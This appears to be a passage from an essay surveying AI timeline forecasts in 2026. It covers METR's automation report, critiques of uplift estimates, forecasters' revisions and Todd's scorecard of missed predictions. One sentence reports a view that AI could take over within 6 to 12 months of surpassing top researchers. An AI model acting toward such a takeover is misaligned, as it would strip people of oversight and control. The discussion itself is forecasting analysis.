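(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 36%

The surviving runs would then be a poor guide to 2027. The authors' overall forecast also gave weight to the slower methods. That seems wise, because AI did badly on METR's judgement tasks the same month.

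### Explaining the model's error

Lifland and colleagues considered different inputs and changes to the model, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding when AI is already close to automating it. Another, which the filtered runs suggest, is that AI's taste was better than the group had assumed. The model may also have been roughly right, and METR's guess about AI's share too high.

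Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, leans towards this last explanation. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then grew doubtful after working out what they implied. Besides the argument that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more chips for experiments, Tadepalli questions the labour uplift. An explanation of the acceleration that relied on AI labour had used an uplift of 7. If one person working seven times as fast is worth 49 people, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best AI models:

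1 − 1 ÷ 49 ≈ 98%

Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI had put a similar question to its own researchers, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning that is an uplift of only

(1 ÷ 0.6)^0.5 ≈ 1.3

The comparison is too harsh because 1.3 leaves out any help from GPT-5.2, which was already a useful coding assistant. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be higher. But for the total uplift to reach 7, GPT-5.2 would have had to provide an uplift of more than 5 by itself, which is much harder to believe.

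Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in autumn 2026, although its reported research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. Catching up should have been difficult if better in-house AI already determined which company led. The argument is only suggestive, because companies' unreleased models may still differ a lot.

### Other forecasters

Some forecasters had changed their estimates before METR's report. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. On large programming tasks whose results are easy to check, AI's time horizon seemed to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected it to be 4 times longer. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's work,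 it seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. The revision therefore mostly reflected a change in how useful Greenblatt thought AI could be despite its uneven abilities.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He based this estimate on public tests. On one, AI systems went from reproducing about a fifth of research papers' results to nearly all of them in fifteen months. On another, which asks AI to fine-tune small models, they reached 25–28%, compared with 51% for human teams.

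Clark thought AI could not yet invent radically new ideas but might not need to, because researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it, and insights like the Transformer are rare. This is a good argument that AI could keep the field moving, but a weaker one that AI could match the best human researchers, since the rare insights may account for much of the long-run progress.

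More people revised their forecasts in November. Cotra wrote that extrapolating the acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covers a series of such revisions. In one, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), recalled expecting earlier that year that superintelligence would take at least most of a decade. Patel now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. That progress is relevant evidence, though proofs are much easier to check than research plans.

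Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He also thought many people were belatedly accepting what the companies had been saying for months. If so, the size of the November revisions is a poor measure of how much METR's report added.

Ege Erdil expected a much longer wait, giving a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on 27 November. Even that may be earlier than Erdil's previous view, which Epoch AI had described as a wait of several decades, but the two statements may not refer to the same milestone.

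Tadepalli finds it suspicious that so many people revised their forecasts in the same direction. This is a fair criticism of anyone who updates on signs of fast progress but dismisses signs of slow progress as noise. It applies less to Kokotajlo, whose forecast dates had moved later throughout 2025.

### Todd's scorecard

If forecasters have mostly been too slow, they might reasonably shorten their dates by more than each new result requires. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with events over the previous eighteen months. Todd started from a March 2025 article, then used formal forecasts by Todd and others for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, along with a survey of researchers, published revenue figures and company leaders' statements.

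| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
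| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who heard them promise a result in six months and expected it in six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

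The mathematics answer was the worst miss. It came from a December 2024 survey, in which researchers gave a later date than the 2050 from a similar survey a year earlier, though the solution was less than two years away. Todd also did badly, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

Todd blames two habits for forecasts that predicted too little progress. One was assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade. The other was expecting a test score to rise by a fixed number of percentage points when it was multiplying. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress would take it from 10% to 20%, but Todd had expected something nearer 12%.

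The scorecard still has a serious selection problem. Todd chose the questions after seeing many of the outcomes, and personally judged the informal predictions in the March 2025 article. Many of the forecasts also hadn't reached their deadlines. If AI beats an end-of-2026 forecast by July, a scorer can immediately count the forecast as too slow, but nobody can show that a forecast was too fast until its deadline. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion, for example, looked too high in October but could not yet count as a miss.

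The questions also overlap, since one unexpectedly good year for AI coding and mathematics would raise the test scores, the time horizon and the revenue together. The six misses in the same direction may therefore be closer to two or three independent ones. The direction of the error is probably real, because the panel recorded its forecasts beforehand and several misses were very large. It is much less clear how far to correct the next forecast. In Epoch AI's separate scoring of predictions for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so Todd's results don't show whose long-range dates to trust.

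### After automation

Every question on Todd's scorecard is about how soon AI reaches some level. Forecasters can bring such dates forward by years without changing their view of how far AI could go once it takes over research, and the AI Futures Project did nearly this in its April update. Its dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier, and its dates for automated coding moved by a similar amount, so the interval between the two hardly changed.

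In December 2025, Lifland's inputs to the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, because AI might also speed up chip design and manufacturing, and because companies could move to research that needs fewer experiments. Both reasons concern the compute ceiling and don't imply that software has more room to improve.

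In August, the group made two changes to its model that affected the interval in opposite directions. It began to allow for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast transitions less likely. The second change was the revision closest to a change of mind about headroom. Early results from a test of research taste led Lifland to expect AI's taste to improve faster and to widen the estimated gap between the best and the median researcher from 3.7 times to 4 times. With the wider gap, the group's formula gives a taste of 64 at nine standard deviations above the median, up from about 50.

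Brendan Halstead, the third author, adjusted the results by hand. Halstead capped the time from automated coding to expert-level AI at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations, because the model leaves out AI's help with chips. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case research has slow steps that the model omits.

In November, the authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Suppose one of them put 70% on a superhuman AI researcher by then and 50% on the broader system. Since the broader system would almost certainly be a superhuman researcher too, the chance that it follows in time is

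0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 71%

The first step is most likely to come during 2027, so the second would have to follow within months. But a system that barely beats the top experts would satisfy the forecast, so the forecast implies little about how far AI could surpass them.

Other forecasters have different views of the same interval. Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, and reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps two years after it matches the best AI researchers. Clark says the future after automation is nearly impossible to forecast.

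Tadepalli argues that METR's report should not have changed anybody's view of this interval. People with later dates often accept that AI will automate AI research but expect progress to stall afterwards, because other fields need data that companies can't easily collect. METR studied only AI research at one company, so its report gives no evidence about whether there is a ceiling between an excellent AI researcher and general superintelligence.

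This seems right for fields outside AI. Within AI research, the doubled pace counts only against a limit very close to present systems.

Erdil was sceptical of software-only acceleration in 2025. In November 2026, Erdil nevertheless gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, even though Erdil's median for full automation was eleven years later. Anyone certain that a shortage of chips or discoveries would prevent such an explosion should have given a probability close to zero.
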